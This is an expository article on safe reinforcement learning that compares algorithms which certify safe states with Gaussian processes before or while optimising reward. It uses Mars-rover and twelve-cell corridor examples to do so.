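# Interleaving safety verification with reward optimisation in safe reinforcement learning

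## The problem: unknown hazards and unknown rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns which behaviour yields the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints that the agent must respect, often while it is still learning. Robots and medical treatments are typical applications because a single bad trial can wreck the robot or injure the patient.

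Many such agents start out not knowing which situations are dangerous or which ones give rewards. Learning about either takes trials, and a trial spent identifying hazards may earn no reward. Researchers have proposed quite different schedules for the two tasks, and the choice affects how many trials the agent needs, how long it computes before each move, and how reliable its safety guarantee is.

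### A rover looking for samples

The field's stock example is a planetary rover. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) describes how NASA ran its Mars rovers. At the end of each Martian day, the rover sent panoramic images to Earth, where operators identified science targets and hazards and planned the next day's path, typically less than 100 metres. Communication delay is one reason to want more autonomy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the delay as 16.6 minutes for the Mars Science Laboratory, a rover that could travel about 20 metres at top speed before new instructions arrived.

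Suppose the rover must find rock samples and keep off steep ground. Its map is a grid of squares, and each square is a state s. In each state the rover has a few actions, such as staying put or driving to a neighbouring square, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The reward r(s) is a number for the scientific worth of being in square s. Because a sample found today is worth more than one found next year, the rover multiplies any reward τ steps ahead by γ^τ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. States, actions, rewards and a rule for how actions change the state form a Markov decision process, or MDP.

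Safety enters as another function of the state. Let g(s) be a measure of how safe square s is, and h the lowest value that the rover can tolerate. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set the task as follows, with s₀ as the present state:

maximise the expected value of Σ γ^τ r(s_τ), summed over τ = 0, 1, 2, …

subject to g(s_τ) ≥ h at every step τ.

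The agent doesn't know r or g in advance. In the basic version of the problem, it knows how its actions move it around the map, and it takes noisy readings of r and g in the squares it visits. The safety constraint applies during learning as well as to the finished policy. Safety alone would be easy to achieve because, as Wachi and Sui point out, the safest policy is often to stay still.

In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent must balance trying new things against exploiting what already works. When the hazards are also unknown, each step has three possible uses. The first is *safety exploration*, in which the agent visits a place to learn more about the safety constraint g, whatever the reward there. The second is reward exploration, in which it visits a place to learn more about the reward r. The third is reward exploitation, in which it collects the highest reward it knows of. Wachi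 and colleagues called this a three-way trade-off. One step can serve more than one purpose, since a rover that enters a new square learns both its reward and something about the slopes around it. But the purposes often conflict. The rover learns most about slopes at the edge of the known safe ground, where there may be no samples to collect.

### A limit on every state, or a limit on the total

The condition g(s) ≥ h applies at each step separately. Much of the literature uses a looser condition, a limit on a policy's expected total safety cost. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and these two lie near opposite ends of the range. Let c(s, a) be the safety cost of taking action a in state s, so that high values are now bad. The cumulative version requires the expected discounted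 sum of c to stay below a budget, while the per-step version requires c to stay below a threshold at every step with probability one. An MDP with either kind of constraint is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

Suppose that driving into a crater has a cost of 1 and ends the run, everything else has a cost of 0, and there is no discounting. A budget of 0.1 on the expected total cost then permits a policy that drives the rover into the crater in one run out of ten, which the per-step constraint forbids. A budget is much better suited to wheel wear, which accumulates, than to a loss that happens once.

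Budgets are popular because the expected total cost has the same form as the expected total reward, so an algorithm can combine the two with a suitable weight and treat the problem much like an ordinary one. Wachi and colleagues also found that algorithms built on a cumulative budget usually aim to be safe once learning has converged and only encourage safety before that, while those built on per-step constraints typically try to guarantee safety during training as well. The stricter constraint usually means giving up some reward.

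A constraint that keeps the realised total cost within a budget can be rewritten as a per-step constraint with a moving threshold. Suppose the agent tracks its remaining budget, which starts at the full amount, falls by the cost of each step, and is rescaled for discounting. The total then stays within budget exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining at that step.

Both forms remain in use. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget on expected discounted cost and requires every learning episode to meet it. The agent starts with a cautious policy, obtained from old data or a simulator, instead of a list of safe states. It falls back on this policy whenever the costs so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future costs would reach the budget. The question of when to verify safety and when to optimise reward arises most sharply in methods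 that use the per-step form, and these methods need to start from states already known to be safe.

### What the agent must have at the start

An agent that knows nothing about g cannot guarantee anything, including the safety of its first move. Two assumptions, which go back to two papers, make the problem solvable. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the SafeOpt algorithm for choosing among options when some may be unsafe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended the idea to an agent that has to travel from state to state.

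The agent needs a *safe seed*, a small set of states that it knows to be safe before learning starts. For the rover, this could be the flat ground around the landing site. In the version by Turchetta and colleagues, the agent must be able to get from any seed state to any other without leaving the seed, so a single state with a "stay" action is enough.

The seed also limits what the agent can find. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) notes that the agent may never discover the best option if unsafe ground separates it from the seed. Guarantees in this field therefore compare the agent with the best result it could have reached safely from its seed, rather than the best result overall.

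The other assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar states have similar safety values. Without it, a reading in one square would not help predict the safety of the next, and the agent could learn whether a square is safe only by driving into it. Real hazards often vary gradually. A rover that slips badly in one spot will probably slip a metre further on. Sui and colleagues' clinical work on spinal cord stimulation relied on the same assumption, with physicians starting from well-studied settings and moving on to similar ones. The assumption fits poorly around rocks and cliffs, where safety changes abruptly.

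Formally, smoothness means that the values of g at any two states s and s′ differ by at most L · d(s, s′), where d is the distance between the states and L is the Lipschitz constant.

### From readings to certificates

To turn scattered noisy readings into statements about unvisited ground, most of these methods use a *Gaussian process*. This is a statistical model that predicts an unknown function at unvisited points and attaches a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. Its main ingredient is a kernel k(s, s′), a formula for how strongly the values at two states should resemble each other. Let y be the list of readings so far, K the table of kernel values between all the measured states, kₛ the list of kernel values between s and those states, ω² the variance of the measurement noise, and I the identity matrix. If the model starts from an average of zero, its prediction μ(s) and the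 variance σ²(s) of that prediction are

μ(s) = kₛᵀ (K + ω²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − kₛᵀ (K + ω²I)⁻¹ kₛ.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is small near places the agent has measured and returns to its starting value far from them.

The agent uses these to form a lower bound l(s) = μ(s) − √β σ(s) and an upper bound u(s) = μ(s) + √β σ(s). A larger β makes the agent more cautious. The theoretical value of β depends on how irregular g may be, how much can be learned about g from the readings, and the probability of failure δ that the designer accepts. With that value, g lies between the bounds at all states and times simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ is the accepted chance that the bounds are wrong, not a budget for planned visits to unsafe states. Turchetta and colleagues also intersect each new interval with the previous one, so the intervals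 never widen and the set of states judged safe cannot shrink.

A *certificate* is a justified statement, usually holding with a stated probability, that a state, action or policy satisfies the safety constraint. The Lipschitz constant lets the agent certify a state it has never visited. Suppose s′ is already in the safe set. Then g(s) is at least g(s′) − L · d(s, s′), and g(s′) is at least l(s′). The agent can therefore certify s whenever

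l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

Suppose slopes above 25 degrees are unsafe for a rover, and g is 25 minus the slope in degrees, so the safety threshold h is 0. In the rover's current square, the model predicts g = 8 with a standard deviation of 1. With √β = 2, the bounds are 6 and 10. If L is 2 degrees per metre, the rule gives 6 − 2 × 3 = 0 for a square 3 metres away, which just meets the threshold, so the rover can certify it. At 4 metres the result is −2, so the rover cannot certify the square. The square may still be safe, because if the true value of g in the current square were 10, the top of the interval, the same calculation would certify squares up to 5 metres away.

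Practice is sometimes looser. In their experiments, Turchetta and colleagues judged safety directly from the Gaussian process bounds and used L only to decide where to measure. They also fixed β at 2, which puts the bounds about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the mean. With this setting, they aimed for safety in each iteration rather than jointly over the whole run.

### Safe sets and the way back

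A state can be safe in itself but impossible to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a skier who avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift back up. Exploration algorithms of the time assumed that an agent could get from any state to any other, which is false of a crashed helicopter. They therefore allowed only policies under which the agent, if recalled at an arbitrary moment, could still return to its home state with a chosen probability. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently.

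The restriction helped exploration. On a simulated 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, the unrestricted explorer soon got stuck in a crater. Over the same 15,000 steps, an explorer that had to keep a 90 per cent chance of return reduced the uncertainty in its height map, measured as entropy, by about four times as much as the unrestricted one.

Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety for policies and warned against defining it for states, because when actions have random outcomes, the same state can be part of both a safe policy and an unsafe one. Turchetta and colleagues studied the simpler case in which the agent knows exactly where each action leads. In that case, each state either has a safe route home or doesn't, so a set of states is enough to define safety. Later work has built on the safe sets used in their algorithm, SafeMDP.

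A state belongs to the *pessimistic safe set* if it passes three tests. It must satisfy the Lipschitz rule with the lower bound l. It must be reachable, meaning that the agent can get to it in one move from a state already in the set. It must also be returnable, meaning that some path leads from it back to the set through states that all satisfy the Lipschitz rule. Wachi and colleagues illustrate the last two tests with an island of safe squares surrounded by unsafe ground, which the agent cannot reach safely, and a basin with no way out, from which it cannot return. The agent may visit only states in this set, which grows as readings come in.

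The *optimistic safe set* uses the same tests with the upper bound u in place of l. It contains every state that could still be safe under the best values the data allow, so the agent can rule out all others. Wachi and colleagues had already used such a best case, and *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) defines the set in nearly the same way as above, but subtracts a small margin because noisy measurements never reveal g exactly. The agent still has something to learn about the safety of states that pass the tests with u but not with l.

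Only some certified states are *expanders*, where a measurement might certify further states. A certified state s is an expander if some uncertified state s′ satisfies u(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. The rover's square in the numerical example is an expander, provided that the squares 4 or 5 metres away are not already certified from elsewhere.

On each iteration, SafeMDP updates the bounds and the pessimistic safe set, lists the expanders, and sends the agent by the shortest safe path to take a reading at the expander with the widest interval between l and u. It stops when no expanders remain or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of readings, has certified everything it could safely reach at accuracy ε. The proven limit on the number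 of readings increases as the safely reachable region grows and as ε shrinks.

The SafeMDP experiment used real elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could manage slopes of 30 degrees, but the experiment set the limit at 25 for caution. Within 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area. A version without the returnability test soon reached a state from which it had no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the slope limit eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did random exploration. A version that measured wherever uncertainty was highest, without regard to expanders, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

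Current work keeps the same structure. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) also start from a safe seed and a Gaussian process, and check whether each state is itself safe, whether the robot can reach it safely, and whether it can get back. They extend these checks to moves with random outcomes, such as a rover skidding on sand, which they say earlier methods of this family did not properly account for.

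SafeMDP has no reward to maximise, and it stops once it has mapped the safe region. An agent that also has a task must interleave this mapping with work on the task.

### A corridor of twelve cells

A small example helps compare the competing schedules. An agent is in a corridor of cells numbered 1 to 12, where cells 11 and 12 are unsafe. It starts in cell 2 with a safe seed of cells 1 and 2, which it knows are safe. At each step it stays or moves one cell left or right. In any cell k, it gets a reading that shows whether cell k + 1 is safe. Taking a reading doesn't use a step.

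| Cell | Reward per step | Truth | What the agent knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | safe | safe |
| 2 | 0.3 | safe | safe |
| 3 | 0.1 | safe | unknown |
| 4 | 1 | safe | unknown |
| 5 to 10 | 0.1 | safe | unknown |
| 11 and 12 | 0.1 | unsafe | unknown |

The agent does not know that cell 4 has the highest reward or that the danger begins at cell 11. Before any reading, its pessimistic safe set is cells 1 and 2, and its optimistic safe set is the whole corridor. Cell 2 is the only expander, because a reading there can certify cell 3, whereas a reading in cell 1 would only confirm cell 2. Once cell 3 is certified, it becomes the next expander, and so on up the corridor. The agent can always walk back the way it came, so returnability never fails here.

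If the agent reaches cell 10, the reading there shows that cell 11 is unsafe. This also rules out cell 12, because the agent can reach it only through cell 11. Both safe sets now consist of cells 1 to 10, and no expanders remain.

The best safe policy is to walk to cell 4 and stay there. Starting from cell 2 with γ = 0.9, its discounted return is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.49, where 10 is the discounted value of earning 1 at every step forever. Staying in cell 2 gives a return of 3. To get the higher return, the agent must certify cells 3 and 4. It must also decide how much more to certify, and when, without having seen the rest of the corridor.

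Published algorithms make that decision in three ways. *Two-stage methods*, such as StageOpt (Sui and colleagues) and SNO-MDP (Wachi and Sui), finish safety exploration before they optimise reward. *Joint methods*, such as SafeOpt and SafeExpOpt-MDP (Wachi and colleagues), weigh safety exploration against reward at every step or episode. *Goal-directed methods*, such as GoOSE (Turchetta and colleagues, 2019), certify a state only when the reward objective makes it worth visiting.

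## Certifying the safe region first, then optimising reward

StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018 as an alternative to SafeOpt, changes its objective only once. It first maps the safe region, much as SafeMDP does, and then looks for the highest reward inside it.

### Why separate the two tasks?

Separating the two tasks helps most when safety and reward are very different quantities. For example, a robot hand might have to stay below a temperature limit while it looks for the best gripping force. An agent that interleaves the tasks must repeatedly decide whether a safety reading or a reward reading would be more useful. SafeOpt decides by comparing how uncertain the two are, but there is no natural way to compare an uncertainty of 3 degrees with one of 3 newtons, and changing the units can change the decision. StageOpt avoids this comparison by expanding the safe region first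 and optimising reward afterwards.

Safety and reward may also need different measurements. In Sui and colleagues' work on spinal cord stimulation, physicians look for patterns that help a paralysed patient grip. The patient can say whether a pattern is comfortable, but its benefit must be measured separately. With a safety stage first, physicians can ask only about comfort until they know which patterns the patient tolerates.

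The second stage can then use any standard optimiser that suits the feedback. Patients often find it easier to say which of two patterns works better than to score each one. For such cases, Sui and colleagues replaced their usual optimiser with one built for pairwise comparisons and left the first stage unchanged.

Separation also makes the reward problem easier to solve. During mapping, each reading can change where the agent may go, so to plan well the agent would have to consider which states every future reading might make available. Once the safe region stops changing, the agent faces an ordinary optimisation problem with a fixed list of permitted states. Wachi and Sui take a stepwise approach because uncertainty about safety no longer matters when the region is fixed. They can then reuse existing algorithms and the existing arguments that those algorithms find a near-optimal policy.

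### StageOpt

StageOpt is for problems where any certified option can be tried next, whatever the last one was. For example, a physician can switch between any two certified stimulation patterns, whereas a rover has to drive from one square to the next. Each option x has an unknown reward f(x) and an unknown safety value g(x), which must be at least h. There can be several safety functions, each with its own threshold, and an option must meet all the thresholds.

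The algorithm fits one Gaussian process to the reward and another to each safety function. Its first stage follows SafeMDP's loop, except that the agent does not have to travel to the options it samples. Each iteration updates the bounds, certifies new options with the Lipschitz rule, and takes a reading at the expander with the widest interval, where a reading is most informative. If there are several safety functions, the algorithm also compares widths across them, so the problem of comparing quantities in different units can return in this stage.

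The stopping rule also comes from SafeMDP and ends the stage when every expander's interval is narrower than ε. Sui and colleagues justify this in their proof by showing that, with intervals that narrow, the agent knows the safety values at the expanders almost exactly. Either the next reading will certify something new and the stage continues, or the agent has already certified everything it could at accuracy ε. In their simulations they used a simpler rule, ending the stage when the region had not grown for 10 iterations, or after 80 iterations at most.

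A small ε requires many readings. If each slope reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree and √β is 2, the interval after n readings in one place is roughly 4/√n degrees wide, ignoring nearby readings. An ε of 1 degree then takes about 16 readings, and an ε of half a degree takes about 64. Many of these readings can fall next to unsafe ground. Measuring a state there will never certify its unsafe neighbour, but the state remains an expander until its upper bound drops far enough or its interval shrinks below ε.

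In the second stage, StageOpt uses GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm for finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy readings. At each iteration it measures the certified option with the highest value of

μ_f(x) + √β σ_f(x),

where μ_f and σ_f are the predicted reward and its standard deviation. Suppose pattern A has a predicted reward of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and pattern B has a predicted reward of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. With √β = 2, the upper bounds are 6 for A and 8 for B, so the algorithm tries B. If the new readings leave B's prediction at 4 but cut its standard deviation to 0.5, B's upper bound falls to 5 and the algorithm turns to A. An option can have a high upper bound because it is good or because the agent knows little about it, and measuring it soon shows which.

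Sui and colleagues could prove the guarantee for each stage separately. Like SafeMDP, the first stage is guaranteed to map the safe region safely and completely, to accuracy ε. GP-UCB then searches the certified region and, with probability at least 1 − δ, finds an option whose reward is within a chosen margin ζ of the best one there. Neither proof assumes any relationship between the safety function and the reward function.

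### SNO-MDP: adding travel

An agent moving through an environment can't jump to the expander it has to measure. The first step of Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, therefore follows SafeMDP and sends the agent to each chosen expander along a path inside the pessimistic safe set.

Walking to each measurement takes steps that StageOpt doesn't need. Turchetta and colleagues had already noted that always choosing the most uncertain expander can mean long trips between measurements, for example when two uncertain places lie at opposite ends of the map. SNO-MDP makes some use of these trips by updating its models of both safety and reward on the way. Wachi and Sui used the shortest path in their experiment, but they point out that the agent could instead take a route that favours squares with uncertain safety values, so that it learns more as it travels.

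Once the map is complete to accuracy ε, SNO-MDP freezes the pessimistic safe set and begins its second step. Each state s now gets an optimistic reward,

U(s) = μ_r(s) + √α σ_r(s),

where μ_r and σ_r come from the reward model and α plays the same part for reward that β plays for safety. The second term is an exploration bonus, which makes poorly known states look more attractive. The planner then solves

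J(s) = max [U(s′) + γ J(s′)],

where the maximum runs over the states s′ in the frozen set that the agent can get to in one move. J(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent could expect from s onwards if the optimistic rewards were correct.

Value iteration, a standard method, solves this equation by starting with a guess for J in every state, using the right-hand side to compute a better guess, and repeating until the values converge. The agent then moves to the best neighbouring state, takes a reading, updates U and plans again. GP-UCB considers only the option it is about to measure, but this method also weighs a distant state's large bonus against the steps needed to reach it. As readings accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the agent increasingly goes where the reward is known to be high.

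Safety now enters this calculation only as a list of permitted states. If that list were not frozen, the planner would have to include the agent's changing knowledge of safety in the state, which would make the problem far larger.

Wachi and Sui proved that, with high probability, the resulting policy is near-optimal at all but a limited number of time steps. That number is their upper limit on the steps needed to map the safe region, so the guarantee does not cover the reward lost during mapping. The allowed shortfall from the optimal value comes from the accepted chance that the safety bounds are wrong and the uncertainty left in the reward model. If the largest possible reward is 1 per step and γ is 0.9, no policy can have a value above 10. With a 1 per cent chance of wrong bounds and a reward uncertainty of 0.02, the allowed shortfall is 10 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.3.

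### The corridor, mapped first

In the twelve-cell corridor, the first stage takes the agent to the far end. On its second move it reaches cell 4 and collects a reward of 1. The reading there certifies cell 5, which becomes the new expander, so the agent moves on. After 8 moves it is in cell 10, and the first stage ends with cells 1 to 10 certified.

Value iteration over those ten cells gives a plan to walk back to cell 4 and stay there, assuming the agent already knows the rewards in its two seed cells. Otherwise, the exploration bonus might lead it to check cell 1. The return trip takes 6 moves, so the agent settles in cell 4 after 14 moves, compared with 2 for an agent that knew the corridor from the start.

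The detour costs 11 steps at a reward of 0.1 instead of 1, a loss of 9.9 before discounting. How much that matters depends on the discount factor:

| Policy, starting in cell 2 | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in cell 2 | 3.0 | 30.0 |
| Map first, then settle in cell 4 | 4.0 | 89.3 |
| Best safe policy | 8.5 | 98.4 |

With γ = 0.9, mapping first is barely better than never leaving the seed. With γ = 0.99, it gets about 91 per cent of the best possible return, because the agent has a long time to collect reward in cell 4. A longer corridor would increase the loss even if the extra cells gave no reward, since the first stage would still send the agent to the end.

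### ActSafe: when the agent must learn how it moves

The state of a cart balancing a pole is a few continuous numbers, such as angles and speeds, rather than a square on a grid. The agent may not know how its motor commands will change these numbers. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) adapts the two-stage design to systems like this.

The agent's ignorance lies elsewhere in this version. It knows how to score any state and action for both reward and safety cost, but it doesn't know the dynamics, the function f that gives the next state:

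next state = f(state, action) + random noise.

Learning takes place in episodes of T steps, and the expected total cost of each episode must stay within a budget d. Because this constraint is cumulative, a certificate covers a whole policy rather than a single state. The safe seed is likewise a set of policies known to meet the budget, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

From its data, the agent works out which dynamics functions are still plausible. The pessimistic cost P(π) of a policy π is its expected cost under the worst of them. ActSafe certifies a new policy π if some certified policy π′ satisfies

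P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ, and grows with the difference between their actions. This is the Lipschitz rule again, with policies in place of states. Suppose the budget is 25, P(π′) is 24 and D is 3. The total of 27 is too high, so the agent cannot certify π. If further data reduce P(π′) to 21, the total falls to 24 and π enters the safe set.

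Better knowledge of the dynamics can therefore enlarge the safe set without any trial of the new policies. In the first phase, the agent runs whichever certified policy should take it through the most uncertain states and actions. It maximises the expected value of

Σ ‖σ(s_t, a_t)‖, summed over the steps of the episode,

where σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state. The reward plays no part. When it predicts where a policy will lead, the agent assumes the plausible dynamics that would let it learn the most, but it still applies the safety budget under the worst plausible dynamics. After a fixed number of episodes n\*, the agent switches to maximising reward.

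As and colleagues justify the first phase by noting that the best policy may lie outside the initial safe set. An agent that only maximises reward has no incentive to collect the data needed to expand the set to include that policy.

As and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode meets the cost budget. They also proved that, once n\* is large enough, the agent can pick a policy within ε of the best one it could have certified from the seed if it had known the dynamics to accuracy ε. According to them, this was the first result to combine safety with a finite limit on the number of episodes for model-based learning in continuous spaces. The limit grows with the sixth power of the episode length, a factor of 10¹⁸ for episodes of 1,000 steps. This makes it far too large to use as a schedule, so in practice the experimenter has to choose when to switch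 to optimising reward.

The practical version gives up much of what the proof relies on. It doesn't store a safe set, and instead requires each new policy to meet the budget under the worst plausible dynamics. As and colleagues argue that this is stricter than the original rule and keeps the guarantee. The approximations for camera-based control are more serious:

- A group of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process, and the disagreement between their predictions serves as the measure of uncertainty.
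- The planner no longer searches for the worst plausible dynamics. It adds a penalty for uncertainty to the safety cost, with a weight that the experimenter tunes.
- The optimiser keeps policies within the budget only if its estimates of reward and cost are unbiased, which As and colleagues could not formally ensure.
- There is no safe seed. The agent first collects data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, which stands in for a supervised trial period.

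#### Experiments

The closest test of the theory used Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The agent explored for ten episodes, then used the model it had learned to plan for reward. ActSafe incurred no safety cost during learning, As and colleagues report. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored uncertainty was unsafe. So was OPAX, which explores in a similar way but without a safety constraint. Because ActSafe was cautious, its final reward was lower than either's.

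The camera-based tests used Safety Gym, which simulates robot tasks with obstacles. Episodes had 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25, each run had 5 million training steps, and the policy had about 750,000 parameters. On all the tasks with the simplest robot, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than three established algorithms (CPO, LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag), though its reward was slightly below LAMBDA's. These results exclude the 200,000 warm-up steps, so they don't show that an untrained agent can learn safely from the start.

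Other experiments test the value of exploring first more directly. As and colleagues changed three Safety Gym tasks so that the agent got little or no reward until it was near the goal. ActSafe did substantially better than an agent that pursued reward from the start, and broke the constraint once across the three tasks. But the reward-seeking agent had almost nothing to guide it, so any deliberate exploration would probably have helped.

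A harder version of the cart-and-pole task provides a better comparison, because one of the other agents added an uncertainty bonus to the reward instead of exploring in a separate phase. Only that agent and ActSafe learned anything useful, and ActSafe did better. This result favours a separate phase, but it comes from a single simulated task with sparse rewards.

On the same task, the safety constraint seems to have made exploration more efficient. ActSafe succeeded after 1 million exploration steps, while OPAX failed after 1 million and succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute this to the smaller space ActSafe had to explore, since the constraint kept the cart near the centre of its track, where the reward also was. The constraint might not help as much if the best rewards lay near the edge of the safe region.

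### Is a complete map worth the cost?

The usual objection to two-stage methods is that their stopping rule doesn't depend on reward. An agent that keeps measuring until it reaches accuracy ε everywhere will measure cells it has no reason to visit, such as cells 5 to 10 in the corridor. Wachi and Sui accept this criticism, writing that the full stopping rule takes many iterations and "often leads to the loss of reward". They gave SNO-MDP an optional check that can end mapping early.

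Wendl and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the ActSafe paper, make two further complaints about methods that expand the safe set first. The agent has to learn an exploration policy unrelated to its task, which wastes computation as well as trials. The proofs also cover only the final policy's performance, so earlier policies can perform arbitrarily poorly.

The best reply is Wachi and Sui's proof that SNO-MDP is near-optimal. Once the agent has certified everything it can safely learn about at accuracy ε, its best available policy must stay inside the frozen set, so optimising within that set gives a near-optimal policy. The long walk in the corridor found nothing, but the agent could not have known that beforehand. If cell 9 had paid 2 per step, then with γ = 0.9 moving there from cell 4 would have raised the agent's future return from 10 to about 13.1. Completing the map first keeps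 the agent from missing such a gain, whatever the rewards turn out to be.

This reply shows that a complete map of the safe region is enough to secure the best policy, but not that the agent needs one. A smaller safe set would do just as well if it contained the best option. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) presents SGP-UCB, an algorithm whose first phase aims to certify such a set. In this phase, the agent tries random options from a starting set. It no longer has to certify the whole safe region, but the designer must decide in advance how many rounds to run so that the certified set should then contain the best option with high probability.

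A specific goal can also determine when to stop exploring. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma et al., 2020) studies robots that have to reach a target while carrying an unfamiliar load. At first, the robot may know too little about how the load affects its movement to find any safe route. It explores until it can plan a route that is safe under all the dynamics it still considers possible, then follows that route. The two phases remain separate, but the robot learns only as much as it needs to reach the target safely.

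Such shortcuts need some information about the reward or the goal during the first stage. Physicians who have asked only about comfort don't have it, so they cannot tell which untested patterns are worth certifying. A complete map is also useful when the task may change, because the agent can plan for a new reward without exploring again. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) developed a method for learning a system's dynamics well enough for any task it could safely perform. But they call it "extremely inefficient" for an agent with one known task to explore everything before maximising reward.

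## Pursuing safety and reward together at every step

A joint method has no separate mapping stage, so the agent can avoid detours like the long walk to the end of the corridor. One reading can inform the agent about both safety and reward. In a Gaussian process, the uncertainty at a point depends on where the agent has measured, not why, so a reading on the way to a reward narrows the safety bounds as much as the same reading on a survey. Learning about safety and reward overlaps even more when the agent is learning how its own motors work, because a single model of the dynamics then predicts both the reward and the safety cost of a policy.

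A joint agent can also collect reward from the start, which matters when it is already doing its actual task during the trials. For example, a patient trying out stimulation patterns needs some benefit during the trial as well as after it. A joint agent also doesn't need a set time to switch from verifying safety to optimising reward. Switching too early can leave the best policy uncertified, and switching too late wastes trials. Published joint algorithms provide these advantages to different degrees.

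### SafeOpt: measure the most uncertain useful option

SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015) addresses the same kind of problem as StageOpt, in which the agent can try any certified option next. In the original version, a single unknown function f measures both reward and safety. The agent looks for the option with the highest f and must never try one with f below the threshold h. In spinal cord therapy, for example, f can be the muscle activity that a stimulation pattern triggers. The best pattern triggers the most activity, and patterns with a poor response can be painful or set back the patient's recovery.

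At each iteration, SafeOpt updates its bounds, certifies new options with the Lipschitz rule and forms a set of expanders and a set of possible maximisers. The possible maximisers are the certified options whose upper bound is at least as high as every certified option's lower bound. SafeOpt then measures the option with the widest interval across both sets.

Suppose h is 2 and the agent has certified four patterns:

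| Pattern | Bounds on f | Width | Possible maximiser? | Expander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 to 8 | 2.0 | yes | no |
| B | 4.5 to 7 | 2.5 | yes | no |
| C | 2.5 to 5.5 | 3.0 | no | yes |
| D | 2.2 to 5.8 | 3.6 | no | no |

Pattern A is worth at least 6, so neither C nor D can be the best. But a good reading at C might show that a neighbouring pattern is safe, and C's interval is wider than A's or B's, so SafeOpt measures C. It does not measure D, the most uncertain pattern, because a reading there could neither reveal a new best pattern nor show that another one is safe. Once C's interval is narrower than 2.5, SafeOpt measures B.

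From the first iteration, SafeOpt considers both options that might maximise reward and options that might expand the safe set, although Wendl and colleagues list it among the methods that expand the safe set first and optimise afterwards. It learns about safety and reward together, but it doesn't try to collect high reward as it learns. It picks uncertain options rather than high-reward ones, and its guarantee about reward covers only the option it recommends at the end.

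According to that guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually recommends one within ε of the best it could safely reach. It needs at most t iterations, where t is the smallest number that satisfies

t / (β_t Γ_t) ≥ C (|R| + 1) / ε².

Here |R| is the number of options the agent could safely reach from the seed, Γ_t is the most information that t readings could give about f, β_t sets the width of the bounds, and C depends on the measurement noise. Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side.

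The proof considers the periods between expansions of the safe set, when the intervals of both the expanders and the possible maximisers keep narrowing. For the expanders, the argument is the same as in StageOpt's first stage. Once every possible maximiser's interval is narrower than ε, the agent has found a near-best option in the current safe set. SafeOpt can stop with a guarantee only when every expander's interval is also narrower than ε, so it must certify as much as StageOpt, although interleaving changes the order of the measurements.

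### SafeExpOpt-MDP: what would the uncertain ground be worth?

Wachi and colleagues wanted the agent to explore for safety only where this might lead to more reward. Their algorithm, SafeExpOpt-MDP, is for agents that have to travel, and it solves two planning problems at every step. The pessimistic plan may use only states in the pessimistic safe set, and its value is J̄. The optimistic plan may also use every uncertain state, and its value is Ĵ. The gap between them,

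ΔJ = Ĵ − J̄,

is the extra reward the agent could collect if all the uncertain ground turned out to be safe. In their conference slides, Wachi and colleagues interpret a large gap as a need to explore safety and a small one as permission to concentrate on reward.

The agent then moves to the neighbouring certified state with the highest value of

J̄ + η ΔJ,

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. With η = 0 the agent ignores uncertain ground, and with η = 1 it plans as if all of it were safe. Even then, its next move must stay inside the pessimistic safe set. Later parts of the plan may cross uncertain ground, because the agent will take new readings and plan again before it gets there.

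Moldovan and Abbeel gave every unvisited state the same bonus. SafeExpOpt-MDP instead values a state whose safety is uncertain by the long-term reward that might lie in or beyond it. It also adds a bonus for states with poorly known rewards. To keep planning manageable, the algorithm treats the agent's beliefs about reward and safety as fixed within each plan, so ordinary value iteration can solve it.

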